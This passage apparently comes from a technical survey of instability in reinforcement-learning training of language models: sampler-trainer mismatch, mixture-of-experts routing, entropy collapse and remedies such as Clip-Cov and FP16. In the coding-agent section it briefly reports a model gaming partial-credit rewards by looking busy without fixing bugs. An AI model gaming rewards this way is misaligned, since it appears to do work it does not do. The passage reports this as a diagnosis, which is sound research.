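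One of these was the router. In bfloat16, scores of 0.702 and 0.704 both become 0.703, so the software can no longer tell which expert should win. (The same sensitivity causes trouble in reinforcement learning, where the sampling and training software can choose different experts for the same token.)

Another was the count of tokens each expert receives, which the training software uses to make busy experts less likely to be chosen. Bfloat16 can't represent 257, so a counter that adds one token at a time would get stuck at 256. Real software can count in larger groups, but the totals would still be inaccurate, and so would the corrections based on them.

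The third was the calculation that gives attention each token's position in the text. Using bfloat16 for it caused noticeably more spikes early in training. InfiX AI also lists gradually increasing the batch size, to about 100 million tokens, as a stability measure.

The team added SwiGLU clipping partway through the run, after obvious loss spikes that coincided with extreme values in the last three layers. In the affected experts, 99% of activations were below 10, so the team set the limit at 16 to affect only outliers. The loss rose briefly, then dropped quickly and ended up below that of a run without clipping. This comparison is more informative than the DeepSeek-V4 account, and it suggests that a team can add clipping to a run that is already unstable.

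InfiX AI never had to roll back the run or lower the learning rate in response to a spike. The run still had spikes before clipping, so it stayed stable partly because InfiX AI found their source while the model could still recover.

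## Reinforcement learning collapse when the sampler and the trainer disagree

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on its own output. Most systems use one program to generate that output and another to compute the updates. If the two programs assign different probabilities to the same text, every update is slightly wrong, and the errors can build up until the policy collapses.

### Two engines with the same weights

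The sampling engine, usually vLLM or SGLang, generates responses to many prompts at once, one token at a time. The training engine, such as FSDP or Megatron, processes all the tokens of the finished responses in parallel and computes the gradients. The two engines have separate code, each tuned for its job. The system regularly copies the latest weights from the trainer to the sampler.

The sampler and the trainer can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, because computers round after each operation and the result depends on the order of the arithmetic. In bfloat16, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. The two engines add long lists of numbers in different orders, and the order can even change with the number of prompts in a batch. The resulting gap in token probabilities is called the training-inference mismatch.

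*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from the open model Qwen3-8B. The sampling engine, set to always output the most probable token, began a sentence with "The problem states that". In the training engine, with the same weights, the most probable continuation after "states" was a colon and a line break, at 56%. The two engines assigned similar probabilities to most of the other words.

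Old weights and sampling settings can widen the gap between the sampler and the trainer. A long response may take hours to generate, and by then the trainer has updated its weights. The sampler may also leave out unlikely tokens or use a different temperature from the trainer. *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR* (2026) found that 7 of 55 frameworks, reports and recipes that disclose their sampler trained without correcting for such settings. Applying the same settings in the trainer easily removes this part of the mismatch.

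### How a small gap distorts an update

The importance ratio compares the two engines' probabilities for the token $y_t$ that the sampler chose:

$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{train}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{sample}}(y_t)}$$

Suppose the next token must be "yes" or "no", and every answer earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The trainer gives each token 50%, but the sampler gives "yes" 52%. The gradient pushes the trainer's logit for "yes" up by 0.5 whenever "yes" appears and down by 0.5 whenever "no" appears. The average push is

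$$0.52 \times 0.5 - 0.48 \times 0.5 = 0.02$$

The average push should be zero. Training makes "yes" more probable only because the sampler gives it a higher probability than the trainer does. Multiplying each push by $\rho_t$, which is 0.96 for "yes" and 1.04 for "no", brings the average back to zero.

*Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) calls this unwanted push "drift". It moves the trainer towards the sampler, but the sampler then receives the trainer's new weights and adds its own bias again, so the gap never closes. Supervised fine-tuning is stable even when the text comes from a completely different model, because that text doesn't change as the model learns. Subtracting the group's average reward, as GRPO does, reduces the drift but doesn't eliminate it, because the expected advantage isn't zero for a half-finished answer that is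 already likely to succeed or fail.

Correcting with the exact ratio can give a single token too much influence. If the trainer gives a token 10% and the sampler gives it 0.25%, the ratio is 40, and the token counts as much as 40 ordinary ones. *LongCat-Next* (2026) describes the opposite case, in which the sampler gave a token more than 40% and the trainer gave it about 1%, while the probabilities of the response's other tokens differed by only about 0.001. Without a correction, the trainer learns at full weight from a token it would almost never have generated. The rest of the response then builds on that token, and the LongCat-Next team often traced a response's collapse to one or a few such tokens.

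### Training without the mismatch

The zero-mismatch study introduces VeXact, a sampling engine whose token probabilities match the trainer's exactly, to test whether the mismatch alone can cause collapse. VeXact uses the same model code as the trainer. Its kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size.

The first experiments used REINFORCE, a simple method that makes one update per batch of responses and has no clipping that could mask the effect. The researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with about 30 billion weights, on math problems and validated it on the AIME 2024 competition.

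| Sampling engine | Training reward | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM, before the decline | 0.574 | 0.293 |
| vLLM, after the decline | 0.255 | 0.067 |
| VeXact | 0.753 | 0.534 |

The vLLM run began to deteriorate after step 280, while the VeXact run kept improving. Since only the sampling engine differed, this is strong evidence that the mismatch caused the collapse. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which has no mixture-of-experts layers, was also much more stable with VeXact than with vLLM.

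The researchers then trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO, which made several updates from each batch. To stop the policy moving too far from the one that wrote the responses, GRPO uses a second ratio:

$$r_t = \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}$$

Once $r_t$ moves too far from 1 in the direction the advantage favours, clipping prevents further movement in that direction from improving the objective. The old probability can come from the trainer, which scores the finished response before updating (recomputation), or from the sampler, which passes on the probabilities it used (bypass).

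Recomputation and bypass both failed with vLLM. VeXact kept the training reward at around 0.93. With recomputation, the reward fell from about 0.87 to 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and dropped to almost zero after about step 1,665. With bypass, the reward fell to about 0.4 but stayed above zero, without a comparable loss spike. Repeats with other random seeds, a Llama model and different problems supported the same conclusion, although all the tasks were mathematical.

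Recomputation fails because its denominator is not the probability with which the sampler chose the token. On the first update from a batch, $r_t$ is exactly 1 for every token, so clipping works as if the trainer had generated the text. Comparing the loss under the two denominators showed a systematic error that depended on the sign of the advantage and was larger for tokens with negative advantages.

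Bypass uses the right denominator, but the gradient is still computed from the trainer's probabilities. A change that makes a token more probable in the trainer can make it less probable in the sampler. In the first ten steps of a separate run on school mathematics, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the wrong direction for their advantage, whereas with VeXact they all moved in the right direction. This supports the explanation, though ten steps are little evidence of how the later decline developed.

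### Why average KL divergence missed the early stage

Many teams monitor reinforcement learning with KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The VeXact study used two common estimates:

$$K_1 = -\ln r_t, \qquad K_3 = (r_t-1)-\ln r_t$$

With recomputation, both stayed almost flat for the first 700 steps, even as the reward fell. This is partly because $r_t$ then compares the trainer with a slightly earlier version of itself rather than with the sampler. $K_1$ can also be positive for some tokens and negative for others, so the values cancel when averaged.

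Averaging can hide a serious mismatch even when the software compares the right engines. If a token has a probability of 40% in the sampler and 1% in the trainer, its log-probability gap is 3.7, but in a response of 8,000 otherwise matching tokens it raises the average gap by less than 0.0005. In one of the study's GRPO runs, the average gap was small but the largest gaps were near 1. Both KL estimates rose noticeably with bypass, so they are worth recording alongside the maximum.

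### Whether the learning rate is the real problem

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the mismatch grows as training goes wrong, rather than being a fixed property of the software. In their run of Qwen3-4B-Base, the mismatch surged at about step 300, when validation accuracy collapsed. The gradient norm also rose, which they took as a sign of growing noise, because the useful part of the gradient should shrink as the model fits its data. Cutting the learning rate from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-7}$ suppressed the mismatch without any change to the engines.

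Such a low learning rate slows learning from the start, so the researchers looked for a signal they could use to decide when to lower it. Average response length roughly tripled at around step 110. They proved an upper bound on the gradient error that grows with the square of the response length, so tripling the length raises the bound ninefold, though the actual error may be much smaller. They halved the learning rate every 204 steps until it reached a tenth of its starting value, which prevented the collapse. Halving the rate every 250 steps only delayed the collapse.

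For an 8-billion-parameter model, responses lengthened sharply at step 90, and an interval of 160 steps worked best. The researchers recommend an interval of about 1.8 times the step at which responses lengthen. This is a reasonable starting point, but it is based on only two models from the same family.

The VeXact and learning-rate results are compatible. Removing the numerical difference with VeXact can prevent collapse, and Zhang and colleagues show that smaller updates can stop the difference from becoming dangerous. Drift would explain both, since it adds a push at every update and the learning rate sets the size of that push. Repeating the learning-rate experiments with VeXact would show how much instability remains without the mismatch.

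The size of the initial mismatch also matters. When Marek and Ryabinin trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with an 8-bit sampler, training was stable for 800 steps even without correction. When they also stored the sampler's record of earlier tokens in 4-bit numbers, uncorrected training collapsed within 200 steps. They think a mild mismatch can still destabilise a longer run, so a short stable test is weak evidence that a longer run will be stable.

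### Different experts for the same token

Mixture-of-experts models have a larger mismatch because a rounding error can change which experts process a token. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured the mismatch at 6,000 positions in responses from a mixture-of-experts model, with a dense model (one without experts) for comparison. At each position, they compared the log-probabilities that the two engines gave to the most likely next tokens.

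| | Dense model | Mixture of experts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the gap | 0.079 | 0.336 |
| Gaps larger than 0.5 | 0.003% | 9.87% |
| Largest gap | 1.00 | 10.47 |

The engines chose different experts in 3.69 of the 24 layers on average and agreed in every layer at only 8% of positions. The standard deviation was 0.240 where all the choices matched and 0.457 where at least seven layers differed.

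Even when both engines chose the same experts at the current position, the gaps were about three times as wide as in the dense model. Different choices for earlier tokens might explain this, because their effects carry forward, but the researchers could not isolate that effect. Their results indicate that routing is a major contributor to the mismatch. However, they did not force the engines to use the same experts, so they could not show how much of the mismatch would disappear if the engines always did.

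### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | How it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Identical kernels | Both engines do the same arithmetic in the same order | Slower generation and a lot of engineering |
| FP16 | Both engines round more finely | Large values can overflow |
| Truncated importance sampling | Each token's update is multiplied by $\rho_t$, up to a cap | The cap brings back some bias |
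| Rejection | Training ignores tokens or responses with a large mismatch | Useful data is lost |
| GSPO | All tokens in a response share one averaged ratio | A single bad token is hard to see |
| Routing replay | The trainer reuses earlier expert choices | The choices can become outdated |

Identical kernels prevent the numerical mismatch, but they don't help when the sampler has old weights. VeXact is most useful as a reference against which a team can compare remedies that need less compute before a long run.

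Using FP16 takes much less work. It has ten bits for the fractional part of a number, to bfloat16's seven, so it rounds eight times more finely. Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, found that FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller. They trained a model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve 20–80% of the time, so a sound method should approach 100%. In bfloat16, GRPO peaked at 73% or 84%, depending on the training software, and then collapsed. In FP16, a basic importance-weighted method reached 99% with no loss of speed. Using 32-bit numbers only for sampling also prevented collapse but made generation nearly three times slower.

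Later results with FP16 are less encouraging. In one run by Zhang and colleagues, training collapsed in FP16 much as it had in bfloat16. Yu and colleagues trained a small mixture-of-experts model that averaged 31.0% on five mathematics tests both with FP16 and with no correction. FP16 is still worth testing early, especially for a dense model, because switching to it often requires changing only a setting. The largest number FP16 can represent is about 65,500, so the test should also check for overflow.

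Truncated importance sampling replaces $\rho_t$ with the smaller of $\rho_t$ and a cap, often 2. With that cap, a token with a ratio of 40 gets a weight of 2 instead of 40. The trainer must score every response an extra time, which Qi and colleagues estimate adds about 25% to training compute. In their bfloat16 tests, truncation only delayed collapse. Rejecting whole responses kept training stable, but learning was slow and accuracy stopped rising at 95%.

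In the VeXact study, it worked best to combine capping token ratios at 2 with rejecting responses whose accumulated mismatch exceeded a threshold. The reward then closely followed that of the VeXact run. Rejection worked better when it was based on the mismatch between the engines than on $r_t$, which also includes the intended change in the policy.

A fixed cap affects low-probability tokens most. If the same numerical disturbance multiplies the odds against a token by 2.7, the ratio is about 2.5 for a token with a trainer probability of 10% but only 1.02 for one with 99%. Yu and colleagues therefore tighten the cap as the token's trainer probability rises. Their method had the highest average score on all three mixture-of-experts models they tested. On the smallest, it scored 34.8%, compared with 31.4% for ordinary truncation, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it led by only 0.8 points (69.9% to 69.1%).

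Marek and Ryabinin remove the drift by subtracting the average push, which they estimate from the sampler's 128 most probable tokens. This "score centering" added less than 1% to running time. With a severely rounded sampler, Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 30% training accuracy using score centering, compared with 12% using truncation and less than 5% using any other method. When the sampler's weights were up to 64 steps old, combining score centering with truncation or rejection worked better than using it alone.

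*Sampler Replay* (Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues, 2026) found that adding truncation to score centering slowed learning in several runs and stopped it entirely in one. The paper's method copies the sampler's internal values into the trainer, so that the gradient better describes the model people will use. On box-pushing puzzles, this method reached 55.9% when tokens with a large internal mismatch were also given less weight, compared with 45.6% for score centering. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it needed that weighting to avoid collapse and only matched score centering's final result.

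Another option is to train the policy to reduce the mismatch. In *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) lower a token's advantage when the two engines assign it different probabilities. Penalising every gap slowed early learning and led to a worse final score, so they penalise only gaps above a tolerance.

#### Sequence-level ratios

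GSPO (Group Sequence Policy Optimization) treats the whole response as one unit. As *HISPO* (2026) sets it out, GSPO multiplies the ratios of all $T$ tokens and takes the $T$th root:

$$s = \left(\prod_{t=1}^{T} r_t\right)^{1/T}$$

In a response of 1,000 tokens, a single ratio of 40 among ratios of 1 gives $s = 1.004$. The averaging makes updates steadier, but clipping may have no effect on the bad token. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) adds that giving every token the same ratio makes it harder to tell which tokens helped, and that GSPO often needs tight clipping limits that slow learning.

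GSPO doesn't use the sampler's probabilities, so it doesn't correct the mismatch directly. In Qi and colleagues' bfloat16 tests, it still stayed stable for longer than GRPO with truncation, though its gradient norm eventually became NaN in one run. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) found almost the same learning curves with and without GSPO's importance weights, which suggests that clipping provides most of the benefit. The results also depend on the model. In Yu and colleagues' comparison, GSPO was second best on Qwen3-30B-A3B but left the smallest model no better than before training.

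#### Aligned expert routing

Routing replay makes the trainer use stored expert choices. An early version stored the choices the trainer made when it rescored a response. This kept the choices fixed across successive updates, but they could still differ from the sampler's. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced Rollout Routing Replay, which stores the sampler's choices instead, so it helps even when each batch is used for only one update.

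The system has to record and transfer these choices for every token, and they can become outdated as training changes the router. *PR2* (2026) identifies this as a key source of degradation. Replay also doesn't remove rounding differences elsewhere in the network, so a mixture-of-experts run may still need truncation or another correction.

### What to log from the first step

The sampler should save each token's probability when it chooses the token, because recalculating it later may give a different value. Before the first update, the trainer should calculate the probabilities of the same tokens with the same weights. Comparing the two sets of probabilities gives a baseline for the mismatch.

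According to *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026), the training framework verl logs the first three measurements below, among others, at every step.

| Measurement | What it helps detect |
|---|---|
| Average of $\ln(\pi_{\text{sample}}/\pi_{\text{train}})$ | A broad gap between the engines |
| Variance of $\rho_t$ | A few tokens with extreme ratios |
| Average absolute difference in log-perplexity per response | Gaps that would cancel between responses |
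| Largest probability gap, and responses with a gap above 0.4 | Failures that start with one token |
| Share of tokens truncated and responses rejected | A correction that is discarding too much |
| Share of layers with different expert choices | Routing mismatch |
| Average response length | A surge that may come before collapse |

Validation reward, measured with the sampling engine, belongs in the same log. Training reward alone isn't enough to identify the cause, because entropy collapse can also make it stall and reward hacking can keep it high.

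The amount of warning before a collapse varies. Qi and colleagues saw the mismatch grow before every collapse. In the 4-billion-weight run by Zhang and colleagues, the mismatch surged at about the same time as accuracy fell, but response length had surged almost 200 steps earlier.

It also helps to define collapse in advance, so that a team can stop the run automatically when it happens. For one run, *TRIAGE* (2026) defined collapse as three consecutive updates in which the reward was at most 0.10 and at most 31.25% of prompts had a correct answer among 16 attempts. By this definition, the run collapsed at update 304. After stopping a run, a team can look for a checkpoint from before the mismatch began to grow. Resuming with the same engines and learning rate would probably lead to another collapse, so the team should change at least one of them first.

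## Entropy collapse, entropy explosion and templated reasoning in reinforcement learning

A policy can stop learning even when the sampler and the trainer match exactly. The model samples its most likely attempts most often, so they receive most of the reinforcement, and each update makes the next batch slightly less varied, ending in entropy collapse.

GRPO then has fewer groups with different rewards, and it learns only from those. If a model answers a question correctly half the time, eight independent attempts all get the same reward in only 0.8% of groups. At a success rate of 90% this happens in 43% of groups, and at 99% in 92%. The shortage is more serious on questions the model nearly always gets wrong, because it still has something to learn there but no longer samples alternatives.

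Verma saw entropy collapse in the first version of a search agent, a model that answers questions by looking things up. Its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. The model's attempts became more alike and learning stalled, but the run didn't crash and the loss kept changing.

### How an update changes entropy

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, worked out which updates lower entropy. Let $\pi_k(a|s)$ be the probability that the policy at step $k$ gives to token $a$ after the text $s$, and let $z_k(s,a)$ be the token's logit. For a small update,

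$$H(\pi_{k+1}) - H(\pi_k) \approx -\,\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\text{Cov}_{a\sim\pi_k}\big(\log\pi_k(a|s),\; z_{k+1}(s,a)-z_k(s,a)\big)\Big]$$

The covariance is positive when the tokens whose logits rise most are the ones that were already probable. Entropy then falls.

How the logits change depends on the training method. The natural policy gradient, which measures a step by how far it moves the probabilities, changes each logit by the learning rate $\alpha$ times the advantage $A$. At a given $s$, this gives

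$$\Delta H \approx -\alpha\,\text{Cov}\big(\log\pi(a|s),\,A(s,a)\big)$$

The ordinary policy gradient also multiplies each change by the token's probability, so the result becomes

$$\Delta H \approx -\alpha\,\text{Cov}\big(\log\pi(a|s),\,\pi(a|s)\,A(s,a)\big)$$

Suppose a model can start an answer in two ways, one with a probability of 80% and the other 20%, and only one of them earns the reward of 1. The entropy is 0.500. Taking the advantage as the reward minus its expected value, the natural policy gradient with $\alpha = 0.1$ gives these changes:

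| Rewarded start | Advantage, likely start | Advantage, unlikely start | Covariance | Predicted change in entropy | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The likely one | +0.2 | −0.8 | 0.222 | −0.0222 | −0.0223 |
| The unlikely one | −0.2 | +0.8 | −0.222 | +0.0222 | +0.0220 |

Even when the unlikely start is a real discovery, rewarding it raises the policy's entropy only until both starts are equally probable. Further rewards then lower the entropy.

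The formulas assume that every token in every context has its own adjustable logit, but in a real network the logits share weights. To test the ordinary version of the formula, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and treated each whole response as one action. The covariance and the rate at which entropy fell followed similar curves. The covariance stayed positive throughout, which explains why entropy kept falling. The covariance was higher on easy questions, where the model's most probable answer is usually right.

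A tiny share of tokens accounts for most of the effect. At the first training step, the average token had a covariance score of 0.003, while the top 0.02% averaged 5.65.

### Whether low entropy limits performance

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models on mathematics and programming without any entropy control. The first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. Accuracy $R$ closely followed the curve

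$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. When entropy reaches zero, accuracy reaches its ceiling of $b-a$. From the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, the researchers predicted final accuracy with a typical error of 0.5 percentage points in mathematics and 1.9 in programming.

A fit this good doesn't show that losing entropy stops progress. A model that gets better at a set of questions also grows more certain of its answers, so entropy would fall as performance rose even if the loss of entropy didn't limit progress. When the same researchers deliberately changed the entropy, they found no relationship between its level and performance.

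*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) reports that one method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, yet its 7-billion-weight model still scored 71.0% on the mathematics test MATH500. The best method in the comparison scored 77.2%. Keeping more entropy did not consistently improve scores.

Verma once stopped a good run because its entropy was low. The run was training a mixture-of-experts model on mathematics, and its validation score was 0.586 at step 50, around when Verma stopped it. After Verma resumed the run, the score rose to 0.653 by step 70. Low entropy is a good reason to check whether attempts at the same question still earn different rewards. If they do, and held-out accuracy is rising, the run should continue.

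### Entropy explosion

The traditional way to prevent collapse is an entropy bonus, which adds the policy's entropy, times a coefficient, to the objective. The bonus encourages uncertainty at every token, including those where only one choice makes sense. If the coefficient is too large, spreading probability across tokens raises the objective more than solving the task does, and the output becomes incoherent. This failure can reinforce itself, because once every attempt fails, the rewards no longer differ and the bonus is the main term still changing the policy.

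In Cui and colleagues' tests, coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy steady, but the model did no better than with other methods. A penalty for moving away from the starting model also steadied entropy but lowered accuracy.

Verma's second and third search agents either collapsed or exploded, depending on the coefficient of the entropy bonus. Verma concludes that no constant bonus can work, because the pressure towards collapse changes during training. The steady run at 0.005 suggests that this conclusion is too strong, but a bonus that works at 0.005 and fails at 0.01 is hard to rely on. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) includes an adaptive bonus in its comparison, which adjusts the coefficient to keep entropy above the model's level before training, about 0.37.

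### Clip-Higher and Clip-Cov

Clip-Higher comes from DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Ordinary clipping usually sets its limits at 20% above and below a token's old probability, so a successful token at 1% can rise to about 1.2% before the next batch. For a token at 90%, the upper limit would be 108%, which it can never reach, so the limit restrains rare tokens but not common ones. Clip-Higher raises the upper limit to 28% above the old probability and leaves the lower one unchanged.

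*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested the two limits by removing each in turn during training on mathematics. Removing the upper limit raised entropy, and removing the lower one reduced it. (In that title, "clip-high" means the upper limit itself, which Clip-Higher loosens.)

The change is small, since the 1% token can now reach only 1.28%. Cui and colleagues found that Clip-Higher raised entropy and improved accuracy early on, but training gradually became unstable and accuracy declined. Verma's fourth search agent used Clip-Higher and still collapsed, though later than the first.

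Cui and colleagues' own method, Clip-Cov, acts on the few tokens with extreme covariance. It gives each token $y_i$ in the batch a score

$$c_i = \big(\log\pi(y_i)-\overline{\log\pi}\big)\big(A_i-\overline{A}\big)$$

where the bars mark averages over the batch. From the tokens that score between 1 and 5, the software randomly picks a number equal to 0.02% of the batch and ignores their gradients. In a batch of a million tokens, that is 200. A variant called KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest scores and penalises changes in their probabilities instead.

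Clip-Cov's formula often selects tokens other than the confident choices that Verma describes as its targets. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.3 and the average advantage is zero. A token the model was certain of, in the only correct answer out of eight, scores about $0.3 \times 2.6 = 0.8$, too low for Clip-Cov to select it. A token with a probability of 1% in a failed answer with an advantage of −1 scores 4.3. With these numbers, Clip-Cov mostly protects unlikely tokens that appeared in failed answers. This also slows collapse, because pushing unlikely tokens further down narrows the policy.

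The table shows Cui and colleagues' average scores on seven mathematics tests.

| Method | 7 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| GRPO with Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| GRPO with KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Both covariance methods beat Clip-Higher, especially on the larger model. verl's *Recipe* (2025) provides ready-made scripts for KL-Cov, and the one for the 7-billion-weight model runs on a single machine.

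Clip-Higher and Clip-Cov make collapse less likely without directly rewarding uncertainty, so they are less likely than an entropy bonus to cause an explosion. Neither lowers entropy once it is too high. If entropy starts to climb, the team can lower the upper limit in Clip-Higher or clip fewer tokens in Clip-Cov, since Cui and colleagues found that clipping more tokens raised entropy.

Verma's fifth search agent combined Clip-Higher with Clip-Cov and had no bonus. Its entropy oscillated less and less, settled near 0.73, then fell to about 0.64 by step 750. This was the best of the five versions, though we can't tell from this run how much each method contributed.

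Such stability may not last. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, a 7-billion-weight model trained with Clip-Cov scored 60.8% on MATH500 at step 3,600 and 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses ran up to the length limit, and the share with a properly marked final answer fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Nearly every attempt failed, so most groups had no difference in reward and their advantages were zero. Clip-Cov could not help either, because it gives every token a score of zero when all the advantages are zero.

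### Six attempts to train a coding agent

Verma also tried to train a model with 14 billion weights to fix real bugs, using about 280 tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench. The model could run commands in a sealed copy of each software project. In the first run, it earned a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise. The six runs, SW1 to SW6, come from one practitioner using one or a few GPUs, but few published accounts follow a failing run through so many repairs.

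| Run | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SW1 | Plain GRPO, with no Clip-Cov, KL penalty or entropy bonus | Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and outputs shrank to about four tokens |
| SW2 | Added Clip-Cov and a KL penalty | Entropy oscillated, but the run survived |
| SW3 | Stronger Clip-Cov and KL penalty, different learning rate | Entropy was stable, but reward declined |
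| SW4 | Different averaging of the loss, and partial credit | The first stable reward, but early overfitting |
| SW5 | Scaled to 280–300 tasks, with a constant learning rate | Collapse again at steps 18–22 |
| SW6 | Cosine schedule, lower learning rate, stronger Clip-Cov, KL weight of 0.01, at most ten turns | Stable to step 146, but no learning |

Verma blames the first collapse on an all-or-nothing reward, very few passing attempts and ordinary clipping. This explanation is incomplete, because groups in which every attempt failed produced no update and so cannot have lowered the entropy. The drop more likely came from the occasional group with one success. Every token in the successful attempt got a large advantage, however little it had to do with fixing the bug, and there were few other updates to balance it.

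SW2 kept the policy from collapsing, but the reward still declined in SW3. Verma traced the decline to a length bias in the loss. SW4 therefore averaged the loss within each response before averaging across responses, which gives long and short responses equal weight. It also added partial credit, so that attempts could earn different rewards even when they all failed the tests.

SW5 collapsed after the partial credit was in place, so differences in reward did not guarantee stability. Verma attributes the collapse to keeping the learning rate constant while entropy was falling, and SW6 lowered the rate over time.

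Every run after the first changed at least two things, and SW6 changed five, although Verma presents the sequence as one change per run. The runs therefore show which combinations of changes survived, but they are much weaker evidence of which individual change was responsible. Someone repeating the exercise could start from SW6 and remove one change at a time.

Only about 5% of attempts in SW6 passed any test, even though entropy looked healthy, declining gently from 0.508 to 0.296 by the end. If every attempt had a 5% chance of passing, a group of eight would contain no pass 66% of the time. Attempts in such groups could still earn partial credit for things like running commands and changing code, which a model can do without fixing anything.

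According to Verma, this taught the model to look busy. But the average reward, which included those points, fell from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181 at the end, so the model does not seem to have learned even that very well. A stable run with a flat reward and hardly any real successes needs easier tasks or a more informative reward, and more entropy control would not have provided either.

Verma proposes on-policy distillation as a solution. A stronger model supplies target probabilities for every token of the weaker model's own attempts, so the weaker model can learn even from failed attempts. Verma tried the method only on school mathematics, so it remains untested on these bugs. In that trial, the starting model was already close to its teacher, and the gain was not statistically significant.

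### The echo trap

Agents that act over several turns can also settle into stock phrases. In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small models on a gambling task and two grid games, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and FrozenLake (crossing slippery ice). In the gambling task, the models at first reasoned in varied ways about what the options meant and what they might pay, but later they repeated the same phrases and conclusions. The researchers call this the echo trap.

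The spread of rewards among attempts at the same task often narrowed before performance fell. On FrozenLake, in a model trained with PPO, the spread dropped sharply at step 40 and the average reward collapsed at step 90. In the gambling task, the spread was lowest around step 70 and the average reward peaked at step 120. In Sokoban, the spread and the average reward fell together near step 10, so there was no early warning. The gradient norm spiked at step 90 on FrozenLake, step 170 in the gambling task and step 110 in Sokoban, and the models rarely recovered afterwards.

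A narrow spread of rewards can also mean that the agent has mastered the task, because an agent that always wins gets the same reward every time. A narrow spread is worrying when the average reward is still low or the agent's reasoning has become repetitive.

To prevent collapse, *RAGEN* proposes training at each step only on the tasks with the most varied rewards. With PPO on FrozenLake, keeping 75% of the tasks delayed collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it throughout the run. GRPO benefited less. These runs lasted only 100 to 200 steps, so a longer run might still have collapsed. The models on these three tasks had half a billion weights.

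### Template collapse and the mutual-information check

Entropy falls in the echo trap, so ordinary monitoring may catch it. *RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026) describes a version called template collapse that entropy does not reveal. The model's reasoning varies each time it sees a puzzle, but would fit any other puzzle equally well. Reward may not reveal the problem either, because it depends on the outcome, and an agent can make a good move after unrelated reasoning.

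If $X$ is the input and $Z$ the reasoning, the total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

$$H(Z) = I(X;Z) + H(Z|X)$$

Entropy monitoring measures $H(Z|X)$, the variety among attempts at the same input. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ measures how much can be inferred about the input from the reasoning.

Suppose there are two equally common puzzles, and the model picks at random from four plans for each.

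| Plans | $H(Z)$ | $H(Z\mid X)$ | $I(X;Z)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four for each puzzle, with no overlap | 2.08 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| The same four for both puzzles | 1.39 | 1.39 | 0 |

The entropy for a given puzzle is 1.39 in both cases. Only the mutual information shows that the model's plan in the second case does not depend on the puzzle.

Nobody can calculate mutual information exactly for long texts, so *RAGEN-2* estimates it from the training batch. For each piece of reasoning, the software computes the probability that the model would generate that text after each prompt in the batch. Reasoning that depends on its input should be most probable after its own prompt. Retrieval accuracy is the share of texts for which this is true. With 64 prompts, complete template collapse would reduce it to 1/64, or 1.6%.

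A second estimate uses the size of the difference. For a text of $|Z|$ tokens in a batch of $P$ prompts, it is

$$\frac{1}{|Z|}\left[\log p(Z|X_{\text{own}}) - \log\frac{1}{P}\sum_{j=1}^{P}p(Z|X_j)\right]$$

averaged over all the texts. It approaches zero when a text is no more probable after its own prompt than after the others. The check needs no second model, though the software has to score every text against every prompt.

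In the unfiltered runs, retrieval accuracy fell well before the agents started to fail, while entropy stayed high. Across runs with different settings, the best mutual-information estimate had a rank correlation of 0.39 with task success, compared with −0.11 to −0.14 for entropy. The estimate is therefore the better monitor, but its correlation with success is modest. In one Sokoban comparison, a way of selecting attempts cut the estimate from 0.83 to 0.20 but raised success from 12.9% to 16.8%. Reasoning that merely copies out the puzzle would also score well on this check, so someone should still read a sample of the reasoning.

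*RAGEN-2* attributes template collapse to a weak training signal. When attempts at a prompt earn similar rewards, the gradient from the task is small, but the gradient from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus is equally strong for every prompt, whatever its content. When the researchers sorted prompts by how much their rewards varied, they found that the task gradient grew with the variation, while the penalty gradient stayed flat.

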